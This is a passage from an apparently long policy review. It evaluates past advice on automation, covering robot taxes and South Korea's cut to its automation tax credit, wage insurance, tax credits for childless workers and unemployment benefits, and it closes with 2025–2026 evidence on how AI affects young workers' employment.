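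The premise that there will not be enough jobs is **untested**. Jobs did not run out between 2016 and 2026, but Altman expected a basic income only "at some point in the future", so his forecast could still come true. The advice to pay a basic income was **not adopted** by any large country, although governments and charities followed Altman's advice to run pilots. The effect of a basic income in an economy with too little work is **unknown**. Payments to people on low incomes had mixed effects. Recipients could spend more and worked about as much or slightly less, but in the best American trial the gains in well-being faded within two years.

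## Taxes on robots

Some advocates of a basic income wanted to fund it by taxing the machines that would make it necessary. Another argument for a robot tax was that companies might keep more workers if machines cost more. The term covers any tax rule that makes automation equipment more expensive to buy or own, including the withdrawal of an existing tax break. No country appears to have introduced a direct tax on robots, but in 2018 South Korea cut a tax break for buying them, which is the closest thing to a test of the policy.

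### The proposals

In February 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that when a robot replaces a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, governments should tax the robot at a level similar to the tax on the worker's income. Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea first in world to adopt 'robot tax'* describes his proposal as a way to gain time to retrain the workers most at risk.

Taken literally, this would be a very large tax on cheaper robots. In 2017, a single American earning $50,000 paid about $5,600 in federal income tax, and worker and employer together paid about $7,700 in payroll taxes, for a total of $13,300. Robots made in Korea cost about $22,000 on average, according to Braun's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), so a tax of that size would equal about 60 percent of the purchase price every year. For the most expensive robots, at about $400,000,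 it would equal about 3 percent.

Gates's comparison also leaves out the tax a robot's owner pays on profits. If replacing the worker raises a company's taxable profit by $20,000 a year, the 35 percent US corporate tax of the time brings in $7,000 of the missing $13,300.

The European Parliament had been considering a vaguer version. The 2016 committee draft by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, called for a basic income and also suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could base taxes and social security contributions on those figures. On February 16, 2017, the day before Gates's interview appeared, the Parliament asked for new European laws on robots, including rules on who pays when one causes harm, but it rejected the tax.

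### Objections

Opponents asked what counts as a robot. The industry's definition is a reprogrammable machine that can handle objects and move along at least three axes. A welding arm qualifies, but a self-checkout till and a program that processes invoices do not, although both do work that people used to do. A tax on robots alone would push companies towards other machines, and a tax on everything that saves labour would apply to every computer. Ulrich Spiesshofer, who then ran the robot maker ABB, compared the idea to taxing software. The law review article *They Took Our Jobs!* also rejects the tax as unworkable.

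Another problem with Delvaux's version was that if a welder and a robot make a car door together, and neither could make it alone, no accounting rule can determine how much of the door's value came from the robot.

Korean officials did write a list of automation equipment for a tax credit. It covered numerically controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses, chip-making equipment and machines that spin fibre at 6,000 metres a minute or more, among many other things. The credit gave companies a reason to show that their equipment belonged on the list, whereas a tax would give them a reason to show that it didn't.

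Andrus Ansip, then the European commissioner for digital policy, warned that a country with a robot tax would lose technology companies to countries without one. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) argues similarly that slowing automation in Korea would save no jobs in the long run, because investment would move to places where companies can raise productivity faster. This objection is serious for cars and computer chips, which companies can make in many countries, but matters much less for supermarkets and hospitals, which have to be near their customers. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025) make much the same argument against proposals to tax the use of AI, for example by charging for each token (a small piece of text) that a model processes.

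A robot tax would also raise too little to fund a basic income. The United States has roughly 400,000 industrial robots. If owners paid Gates's $13,300 a year on each, the government would collect about $5.3 billion, or $20 per adult. To raise much more, the tax would have to cover software and computers too, which would make it a general tax on business investment.

### Have machines taken income from workers?

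Supporters of a robot tax believed that automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, and US figures are consistent with this. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo report in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that labour's share of income in private business outside farming fell from 63.6 percent in 1980 to 56.6 percent in 2017. Between 1993 and 2019, the number of industrial robots rose from 2.5 to 20 per thousand manufacturing workers. Weaker unions, foreign competition and the growing power of large companies may also explain the decline in labour's share, so the two trends alone don't prove much.

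Comparisons between places and occupations give better evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* found that, in US local labour markets, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Adachi's *Robots and Wage Polarization* (2023) used the prices of Japanese robots, which make up about a third of US robots. It found that a 10 percent fall in the cost of robots went with a 1.2 percent fall in wages in production and transport jobs. It also estimated that robots raised total US real income by only 0.2 percentage points, and that most of the gain went to company profits.

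Gates also assumed that robots shrink tax revenue. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) reports that tax revenue tended to fall where companies installed more robots, mainly before 2007. However, the fall before 2007 came from taxes on capital, whereas Gates was worried about taxes on workers. Over the full period, revenue also shifted from taxes on labour towards taxes on goods, but that shift was not statistically significant in either half alone.

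### What economic theory recommends

Economists usually advise governments not to tax the machines that companies use. Such a tax makes companies produce less with the same resources, and a government that wants to help poorer people can tax incomes instead. The theoretical case for a robot tax therefore depends on showing that it can do something ordinary income taxes can't.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, first appeared in 2017 and makes a case for a temporary tax on robots. In its model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. Older routine workers chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can't change it. The tax office sees what people earn but not what kind of work they do, so it can't send money only to those workers. A robot tax helps them indirectly by keeping up the demand for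 routine labour, and therefore their wages. But young people can still choose other work, and high routine wages would weaken their reason to do so, so the best tax in the model lasts only until the current routine workers retire.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* is even less favourable to a robot tax. The tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and better-paid professionals, but it widens the gap between routine workers and people in worse-paid manual jobs that robots can't do, such as cleaning. The best policy could be a tax or a subsidy, depending on which gap matters more. Thuemmel calculated that a tax would bring the United States a small gain, which almost disappears as robots get cheaper.

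Acemoglu and colleagues set redistribution aside and asked whether US taxes already push companies to automate too much. Suppose a worker can do a job for $40,000 a year and a machine can do it for $44,000. Without taxes, the company hires the worker. If taxes add 30 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $52,000 and the machine $46,200, so the company buys the machine. The country then uses $44,000 of resources to do a job that $40,000 of labour could have done.

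Those invented tax rates are close to the real ones. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the US taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and software and equipment at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that the best rates would be 16 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital, and that switching to them would raise employment by 5.85 percent. Welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of 0.61 percent more consumption, partly because the extra workers would give up free time.

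If Congress could not make that switch, a tax of about 13 percent on automation alone would raise employment by 1.35 percent in the same model. The tax would apply only to machines doing tasks that suit people better. Acemoglu and colleagues found that this would work better than raising taxes on all machines. A faster press in a plant that already uses presses makes more cheap parts, which creates work for the people who assemble them, while a machine that replaces an assembler at almost the same cost removes a job and adds hardly any output.

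A tax office can't tell these two machines apart, because only the company knows how close the choice between worker and machine was, and it has no reason to disclose it. Lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital wouldn't require that knowledge, so they are the more practical reform. These gains are all model estimates, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how strongly workers and investors respond to taxes.

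Adachi used a different model and reached a more pessimistic result. In it, American companies buy so many robots that a US tax lowers the world price, which benefits the United States at the expense of sellers such as Japan. That gain disappears within two or three years because American companies have fewer robots, and real income falls in the long run.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

From 2002 Korean companies could subtract part of the cost of new automation equipment from their tax bill, on top of the normal deductions. The government that took office in May 2017 wanted to reduce inequality and help smaller companies compete with large ones. From 2018 it cut this credit for all but small companies.

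| Company size | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Credit on an investment of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 percent | 7 percent | 7,000 in both years |
| Medium | 5 percent | 3 percent | 5,000, then 3,000 |
| Large | 3 percent | 1 percent | 3,000, then 1,000 |

A medium-sized company with a profit of 400,000 and a tax rate of 24 percent owed 96,000 before the credit. If it invested 100,000 in automation, the credit reduced its bill to 91,000 under the old rules and 93,000 under the new ones. The world's press called this change the first robot tax, though Tech Wire Asia thought it "barely qualifies as a tax". Under Korean law, a company with assets of almost 500 billion won (about $450 million) can still count as small if its sales are low enough and it doesn't belong to a larger group.

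*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used the reform as a natural experiment, comparing robot installations in Korean industries with those in the same industries in Japan, which has a similar income per person and also uses a lot of robots. After the reform, Korean installations fell by 28 percent relative to Japanese ones. The drop was much larger in Korean industries where many companies lost part of the credit than in those where few did. Braun's thesis contains the full study.

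ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, summarised the study but said the cut for large companies was from 7 to 3 percent, which would make the policy twice as strong as it was.

### Can a two-point cut explain a 28 percent fall?

The cut made robots only slightly more expensive. Over ten years, the normal deductions on an investment of 100,000 save a company about 19,500 in today's money, so with a 5 percent credit the equipment costs about 75,500 after tax. With a 3 percent credit it costs about 77,500, or 2.6 percent more. If this increase caused the whole fall in installations, each 1 percent rise in the cost of robots reduced installations by more than 10 percent.

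Most earlier research suggests a far weaker response. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, investment typically changes by 0.5 to 1 percent when the share of the return that investors keep after tax changes by 1 percent, though a more recent estimate is about 1.5 percent. By a rough calculation, these estimates imply that the Korean cut reduced robot purchases by 1 to 4 percent.

Studies of bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct more of the cost of equipment in the first year, give a different answer. Researchers found that ending a 40 percent bonus cut investment by 17 to 20 percent. In Braun's example, such a bonus is worth about 1,800 on an investment of 100,000, slightly less than the 2,000 that Korean companies lost. If companies respond to both losses in proportion to their size, Korean installations should have fallen by about 19 to 22 percent.

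The measured fall is also very uncertain, so the response could have been small or large. Braun's thesis reports a fall of 28 percent in the introduction to the study but 30 percent in the detailed results, with a margin of error from about 3 to about 50 percent. With a simpler method, the difference from Japan was no longer statistically significant.

Timing is another reason for doubt. The government announced the cut in August 2017, starting in January, so companies should have hurried to buy robots in late 2017. Instead, installations were already falling that year. Electronics manufacturers, among the biggest buyers of robots in Korea, installed about 18 percent fewer. The market for memory chips, one of Korea's main exports, then slumped in 2019. In 2020 the government temporarily raised the credit again, to 5 percent for medium companies and 2 percent for large ones, but installations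 stayed well below their 2016 level, which the pandemic may partly explain.

Some of the other results look too large for a cut of two points. Industries where many companies lost part of the credit installed 76 percent fewer robots than they otherwise would have, compared with industries where few did. The affected companies also reduced their investment in all fixed assets by almost 3 percent of their total assets, when the average company in the sample invested only 6 percent. For a company with $100 million in assets that invests $6 million a year, that is a drop of about $2.8 million. Even if the company spent the whole $6 million on automation, the lower credit would cost it $120,000 a year. Many companies lost less, or nothing, because only about a quarter of large manufacturers claimed the credit.

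Holtmann and colleagues suggest that the cut in the automation credit, as part of a wider change in policy, made companies more pessimistic about future taxes. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment measured the effect of the whole change of government. On the same day, the government also cut a credit for safety equipment by two points, reduced research credits for large companies and raised taxes on major shareholders. The cut in the automation credit probably reduced robot purchases, but probably by much less than 28 percent.

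Korea kept its lead in robots after the reform. It had about 710 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017 and about 1,012 in 2023, still the highest figure in the world, according to ITIF.

### Did Korean companies hire more people?

Holtmann and colleagues (2025) report in their abstract that affected companies increased employment, but their full results are weaker. On average, employment rose 2 percent relative to unaffected companies, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero. Employment rose clearly, by about 4 percent, only in companies with ample finance, as judged by size and age. Total pay at those companies did not rise detectably, so the new workers were probably badly paid.

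Holtmann and colleagues conclude that these companies replaced robots with workers. But their company data don't record robots, and total investment did not fall at the companies that hired more people. Operating profit at those companies rose by roughly 19 percent relative to others, which is hard to attribute to a lower tax credit. Holtmann and colleagues think the old credit had encouraged wasteful automation, but it seems at least as likely that large, established companies did well in those years for other reasons.

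Kang, Lee and Quach studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024). According to Braun, they found that employment rose about 3.8 percent in companies with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $45 million to $180 million), while earnings per worker fell. This does not necessarily mean that anyone took a pay cut. If a company with 1,000 workers on $40,000 hires 38 more on $20,000, its average pay falls almost 2 percent.

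Two other changes could have produced similar results. Korea raised its minimum wage by almost 30 percent over 2018 and 2019, from 53 to 63 percent of the median wage. Doh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Economic Effects of a Rapid Increase in the Minimum Wage*, estimated that this cut employment by about 3 percent in mining and manufacturing companies with ten or more workers. Small companies kept the full automation credit, so they are the comparison group, and the minimum wage may have hurt them more. If it cost a small company with 100 workers four jobs and a larger company none, a difference-in-differences comparison would show a 4 percent gain at the larger company, even though it hired nobody.

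This bias may be modest. Holtmann and colleagues matched companies by industry, assets and spending on staff, and many of the affected companies differed from the others mainly in belonging to a business group. The government also subsidised jobs at companies with 30 or fewer employees. The minimum wage can't explain the fall in robot installations either, because more expensive labour should make robots more attractive. Output per worker rose in the companies that the minimum wage affected most, and Doh and colleagues suspect that these companies replaced low-skilled workers with skilled ones or with machines.

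Korea also cut the maximum working week from 68 hours to 52, starting in July 2018 with employers of 300 or more people and reaching those with 50 or more in 2020. A company that loses overtime hours may hire more people and pay each of them less, which is the pattern Kang and colleagues found. Their comparison of companies above and below a revenue threshold should remove some of the effect of the shorter week.

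Other Korean studies disagree about whether robots replace workers. A paper from the Bank of Korea's research institute found that companies that introduced robots employed about 2 percent fewer people than companies that didn't, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* (Park and Shin, 2025) found that robots raised employment, though at first only in temporary jobs.

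### Evidence from Japan and Norway

Japan used the tax system to make robots cheaper. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, found that companies eligible for a tax credit on productive equipment adopted more robots. Together with the Korean results, this makes it fairly certain that taxes affect how many robots companies buy. Japanese companies that adopted robots also employed more people one to three years later, and their sales grew.

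The Japanese result doesn't show that robots create jobs, or that a robot tax would destroy them. Companies often buy robots when they expect more orders, and they would have hired people for those orders anyway. A company can also grow by taking customers from rivals. If a manufacturer with robots grows from 100 workers to 105 while a competitor without them shrinks from 100 to 90, the two companies together employ five fewer people. Comparisons of whole local labour markets, like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, also count the competitor's losses if it is nearby.

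A government can also change the cost of labour. Norway charged employers a payroll tax of 0 to 14.1 percent of wages, depending on where each employee lived, with the lowest rates in the remote north. A European court ruled against this system, so in 2004 Norway began raising most of the lower rates. In *Taxing Labor*, Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner (2026) compared medium and large companies that expected a big increase, averaging 6.1 percentage points, with others that expected almost none.

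Wages did not fall to offset the tax, so labour became more expensive for the affected companies. They cut employment by 6 percent relative to the others, became more likely to adopt automation and spent more on research. Output per worker rose by about 1 percent for each point of extra tax, but a broader measure of efficiency that also counts machines rose by only 0.07 percent. This is close to what Acemoglu and colleagues mean by excessive automation, in which machines displace workers and add very little output.

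In 2006 European regulators unexpectedly changed their minds, and Norway restored the old rates in 2007. By 2010 the lost jobs had not come back. Ku and colleagues think that companies had switched to ways of working that need fewer people and had no reason to switch back. If they are right, a tax on robots or a cut in payroll tax would protect few jobs in a factory that has already automated, so the timing of such policies matters a lot. People who already worked at the affected companies were no more likely to lose their jobs than others. The people harmed were those whom the companies would otherwise have hired, and they are hard to count because nobody knows who they were.

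The Norwegian evidence suggests that governments worried about automation should consider lowering payroll taxes first. A payroll tax cut doesn't require defining a robot, and it doesn't make production more expensive. But it would lose a lot of revenue, which the government would have to raise elsewhere.

The premise **partly held**. Workers' share of US income had fallen, and robots reduced jobs and wages in the places that used them most, but there is little sign that they reduced tax revenue from workers. Almost everywhere, the advice was **not adopted**. Korea adopted an altered form of it, for reasons that had little to do with robots. The United States moved in the opposite direction with a 2025 law that permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment at once. The results are **mixed**. Korean companies probably bought fewer robots than they otherwise would have,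 but employment did not detectably rise on average, and the gains in some groups of companies may have come from other policies.

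## Wage insurance, unemployment benefits and wage top-ups

Instead of taxing or restricting automation, governments can help people who lose their jobs. In 2016 the US Executive Office of the President called for better unemployment insurance, a new wage insurance scheme and stronger tax credits for low earners. These ideas drew much less attention than robot taxes.

Unemployment insurance, which states run, typically replaces 35 to 55 percent of lost pay for a limited number of weeks while people look for work. White House staff wanted every state to offer 26 weeks, with up to 52 more in states where unemployment was high or jobs were disappearing fast.

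Wage insurance starts paying when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. If a worker loses a job that paid $50,000 a year and takes one that pays $40,000, the insurance covers half of the $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year, for two years. President Obama's version capped the total at $10,000, which this worker would just reach. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would get $10,000 in the first year and nothing in the second.

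The White House report's only advice on tax credits was to "maintain and strengthen" the existing ones. The main one is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low pay through an annual tax refund. In 2017 it was worth up to $5,616 to a single mother of two but no more than $510 to a worker without children. In 2014, Obama and the Republican congressman Paul Ryan had both proposed a larger credit for childless workers.

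### Wage insurance for workers over 50

The United States already had a small wage insurance scheme inside Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme that paid for retraining after layoffs caused by trade. From 2009, TAA workers aged 50 or over could take wage insurance instead of training if their new job paid no more than $50,000. About 30,000 people received it between 2009 and 2021, an average of $5,600 each.

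The age limit made it possible to measure the effect. A layoff affects 49-year-olds and 50-year-olds similarly, so if the 50-year-olds do much better afterwards, the insurance is a likely reason. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used this comparison on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. Hyman and colleagues therefore also looked at workers whose TAA applications had failed and who could not get wage insurance at any age. If employment were 6 percentage points higher just above 50 than just below it among approved workers, and 3 points lower among rejected ones, the estimated effect of wage insurance would be 9 points.

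In the first two years after a layoff, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than workers slightly too young to qualify. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then the eligible workers had earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. The younger workers earned $68,630 over those four years. They would have earned about $190,000 if they had kept their old jobs, so even the eligible workers earned less than half of that.

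Hyman and colleagues found no sign, in pay or in the size and age of the new employer, that wage insurance pushes people into bad jobs. Insured workers were less choosy, but they went back to work about three months sooner, which probably made up for it because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer. The insurance had no detectable effect on moves into growing industries, which supporters had hoped it would encourage.

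The scheme seems to have paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues put its cost at about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration. The government got back about $10,800, slightly more than half of it from shorter unemployment claims and the rest from taxes on the extra earnings.

But the employment effect looks too large. By Hyman and colleagues' figures, about half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among those took wage insurance. So at most one eligible worker in eight (12.5%) received a payment, yet employment rose by as much as 17 percentage points. Some people may have searched harder because they knew about the insurance, then found a job that paid too well to qualify. But only about half of eligible workers had heard of it, and Hyman and colleagues' own model of job search predicts only about half the reduction in time out of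 work that they measured. Even if the true savings were half the estimate, or $5,400, they would still exceed the cost.

Four years is also too short to compare wage insurance fairly with training. Workers under 50 could still retrain, but Hyman's earlier research on TAA suggests that the gains from retraining come slowly, so the comparison favours wage insurance.

A national scheme might work less well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so employers had no reason to take it into account. *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the researchers' summary for the New York Fed's blog, warns that employers might lower their offers if many applicants had insurance. If the employer in the earlier example offered $38,000 instead of $40,000, the insurance would pay $6,000 instead of $5,000. The employer would save $2,000, of which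 $1,000 would come from the worker and $1,000 from the government.

Results from abroad were weaker. A Canadian trial replaced 75 percent of lost pay but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. Germany made workers apply before they started the new job, and few did. The American scheme dropped a similar 26-week deadline in 2009, and far more people used it afterwards. The rules on who can claim and when seem to matter at least as much as the size of the payment.

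### Tax credits for workers without children

Researchers tested a larger credit for childless workers in two randomized trials of Paycheck Plus, a programme that paid a bonus of up to $2,000 a year for three years. The bonus grew by 30 cents for each dollar earned until it reached the maximum, stayed there until earnings reached about $18,100, and then shrank by 17 cents for each additional dollar.

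| Annual earnings | Federal credit, 2017 | Paycheck Plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $383 | $1,500 |
| $10,000 | $383 | $2,000 |
| $20,000 | 0 | $1,683 |
| $25,000 | 0 | $833 |

*Boosting the Earned Income Tax Credit for Singles* (Miller, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reported on the New York trial, which enrolled about 6,000 single adults. Over three years, an average of 77.3 percent of those offered the bonus worked each year, compared with 75.4 percent of the comparison group. The gap was 0.9 points in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 2.6 and 2.1 points in the next two, after people had learned that the bonus was real. The largest gain was 5.8 points in the third year, among men who had been to prison or owed child support.

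Annual earnings after taxes and the bonus rose by $635, or about 6 percent. Roughly three quarters of that was the bonus itself. Earnings from work rose by only about $150, which could easily be chance. People had to apply for the bonus each year, and about 45 percent of those offered it received it in the first year and 29 percent in the third.

By a rough calculation, the bonuses cost about $500 a year for each person offered one, or about $25,000 for each extra person in work. That would be expensive for a job creation scheme, but most of the money went to people with very low incomes.

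The evidence that the bonus reduced poverty is weaker. The share of people in severe poverty, with incomes below half the poverty line, fell from 32.6 to 29.2 percent, but there was no detectable change in the overall poverty rate or average household income. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website run by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, criticised the summary of the main findings for leaving out the disappointing results. It also noted that the trial measured about ten main outcomes. If a programme has no effect, ten independent tests that each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive will produce at least one about 40 percent of the time. After a standard correction for this, the fall in severe poverty was no longer statistically significant.

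Cynthia Miller, the lead researcher, replied that severe poverty is part of poverty and that a bonus this small could not be expected to lift many people over the poverty line. She is right about the size of the bonus. But other members of recipients' households earned about $900 a year less than their counterparts in the comparison group, more than cancelling the gain. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to count the $635 as a gain for the whole household.

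The Atlanta trial, with about 4,000 people, had worse results. Yang, Bernardi and colleagues (2022), in *An Earned Income Tax Credit That Works for Singles*, found that the bonus raised after-tax earnings by $775 in the first year, had no detectable effect on them in the next two, and did not change employment in any year. The charity that helped to run the programme had closed many of its free tax preparation sites by the third year. Participants also lived further apart than those in New York and had less contact with the sites.

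A credit inside the tax code would probably reach more people because they would not have to apply separately. It would still miss many, because only 44 percent of the Atlanta comparison group filed a tax return in the third year. A larger credit would raise the incomes of people who claim it, but the two trials together give only weak evidence that it would bring many more people into work.

### Who gets unemployment benefits

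In 2016 only 27 percent of unemployed Americans received unemployment benefits, down from 36 percent in 2007, according to the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) reports 1.85 million people on state benefits at the end of February 2026. That was about 24 percent of the 7.57 million people unemployed that month.

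The share of unemployed people who receive benefits was never meant to reach 100 percent, since people who quit or have just started looking for a first job usually don't qualify. Cramer and Nunn (2026) estimated in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* that the share who qualify fell by 5.4 points between 2000 and 2024, partly because some states now pay for fewer weeks and more people stay unemployed for longer. The share who receive benefits fell by more than 9 points. Some people who qualify don't apply because they expect to find work soon, find the process a hassle or know too little about it.

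Unemployment benefits vary widely by state. Someone who earned $1,000 a week can get about $500 a week for 26 weeks in Washington state, or $13,000. In Florida the maximum is $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300. During 2025, Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, while the number of people on benefits fell by 12.8 percent.

More generous unemployment benefits lead some people to take longer to find work. According to Hyman and colleagues, studies generally find that each dollar that unemployment insurance costs the government, on net, is worth between 40 cents and $1 to recipients. Wage insurance gives a better return, but it doesn't help people who can't find a job.

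### The pandemic expansions

Congress adopted much of the advice in 2020, in response to the pandemic rather than automation. It added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, paid them for more weeks, and covered self-employed and gig workers for the first time. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could get more from benefits than from their old jobs. The $600 supplement ended in July 2020, and a later $300 supplement ended in September 2021.

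In June 2021, 22 states stopped the extra help early. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues followed people who had been on benefits that April. In the states that stopped early, the share receiving benefits fell by 35 percentage points relative to other states, but the share with a job rose by only 4.4 points. About one more person found work for every eight who lost their benefits. Employers were short of staff that summer, so jobs were easier to find than they would be in a slump.

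The expansion had a serious administrative flaw. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion. States had to pay record numbers of claims through old computer systems, and at first many self-employed applicants could get money without proof of earnings.

In March 2021 Congress also raised the credit for childless workers to just under $1,500, for that year only. Workers received the money in early 2022, after the increase had expired. The one-year increase was unlikely to affect how much people worked, since the New York bonus had no detectable effect on employment in its first year.

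### Why Congress did not make them permanent

The United States still has no general wage insurance. The small scheme for older workers closed to new groups when TAA lapsed in 2022, two years before Hyman and colleagues published their results. A 2012 evaluation contained "serious doubts" about its own findings on wage insurance, and the foreign trials were discouraging. Congress therefore had hardly any good evidence on wage insurance when it had to decide.

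Cost explains only part of why these proposals were not enacted. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005) estimated that general wage insurance would cost about $3.5 billion a year. Even adjusted for inflation, that is less than a third of the extra $15 billion the White House wanted for retraining. Obama's proposal to enlarge the childless credit would have cost about $60 billion over ten years. In 2017, with Ryan as Speaker of the House, Congress passed tax cuts that cost roughly $1.5 trillion over ten years and did not enlarge the credit.

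The people who would benefit are hard to organise. Most workers don't expect to lose their jobs, and those who have just lost one are busy looking for another. NELP's *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?* observed in 2016 that wage insurance was "known mostly within narrow policy circles". But employers pay the taxes that fund unemployment benefits, and they notice when those taxes rise. The taxes averaged 0.59 percent of wages in 2017, or $295 on a salary of $50,000, according to The Century Foundation's *Unemployment Trust Fund Recovery Helping Employers, Not Workers*. They had been lower in only four other years, so states could have afforded to restore the weeks of benefits they had cut after the 2008 recession.

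There was also no visible emergency, since unemployment was below 5 percent when the White House report came out and kept falling until the pandemic. When millions of people lost their jobs at once in 2020, Congress acted within weeks, but it lost interest as they went back to work. In 2021, Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet proposed requiring every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, but their plan did not become law.

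States may act first if the labour market keeps weakening. The number of Virginians on unemployment benefits rose 27 percent in a year, partly because of federal layoffs, and the state legislature voted to raise the weekly payment by $48. The increase does not help people whose benefits have run out. In December 2025 about a quarter of unemployed Americans had been out of work for 27 weeks or more (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks*, 2026), and no state's normal benefits last much longer than 26 weeks.

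The premise **held**. People who lose long-held jobs usually find work again, but slowly or for less pay, whether or not a machine was the cause. Congress did **not adopt** general wage insurance. It adopted larger unemployment benefits and a larger tax credit for childless workers only **in altered form**, as temporary pandemic relief. The results are **mixed**. Wage insurance worked for the older workers who could get it. Pandemic benefits protected incomes, but a very large sum was lost to fraud. The larger credit raised incomes in New York but had no lasting effect in Atlanta.

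## AI policy advice of 2025 and 2026 compared with its predecessors

The advisers of 2013 to 2017 were mostly guessing about machines that employers had hardly begun to use. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been able to look for the effects of AI in payroll and survey data. Most agree that it has not yet caused large job losses across the economy, but they disagree about its effect on people starting their careers.

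### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models could do or speed up.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed in 2022). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 percent,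 against 6 percent overall.

The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that none of this proves AI is the cause. In their February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they argued that higher interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap has widened from 15 to 19 percent since July 2025, long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their sample also leaves out companies founded since 2021 and overrepresents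 large companies.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They took the employment gap between young and older workers in exposed industries and subtracted the same gap in other industries. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries was about 16 percent lower by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18 percent for 2008–09. A second public source gives 12 percent with one method and 2 percent with another.

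Whenever companies stop recruiting, the young are hurt most. The recent episode still looks different because there was no recession after 2022, and older workers in exposed industries apparently kept their jobs, whereas in earlier downturns they lost jobs too. AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributed.

Two 2026 papers on new graduates can both be right, though their results seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Part of the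 fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries, and these graduates, such as an accounting graduate working in a shop, still count as employed.

### Studies that find no clear effect

Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to government records. They ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that this also holds for early-career jobs. Employers had reorganised tasks, and some people who used AI had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings. This is strong evidence about 2024, but it doesn't cover the period after AI agents became able to finish long tasks without help.

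The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how the mix of occupations changes across the United States. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* described its results 33 months after ChatGPT's launch as a picture of stability. An October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

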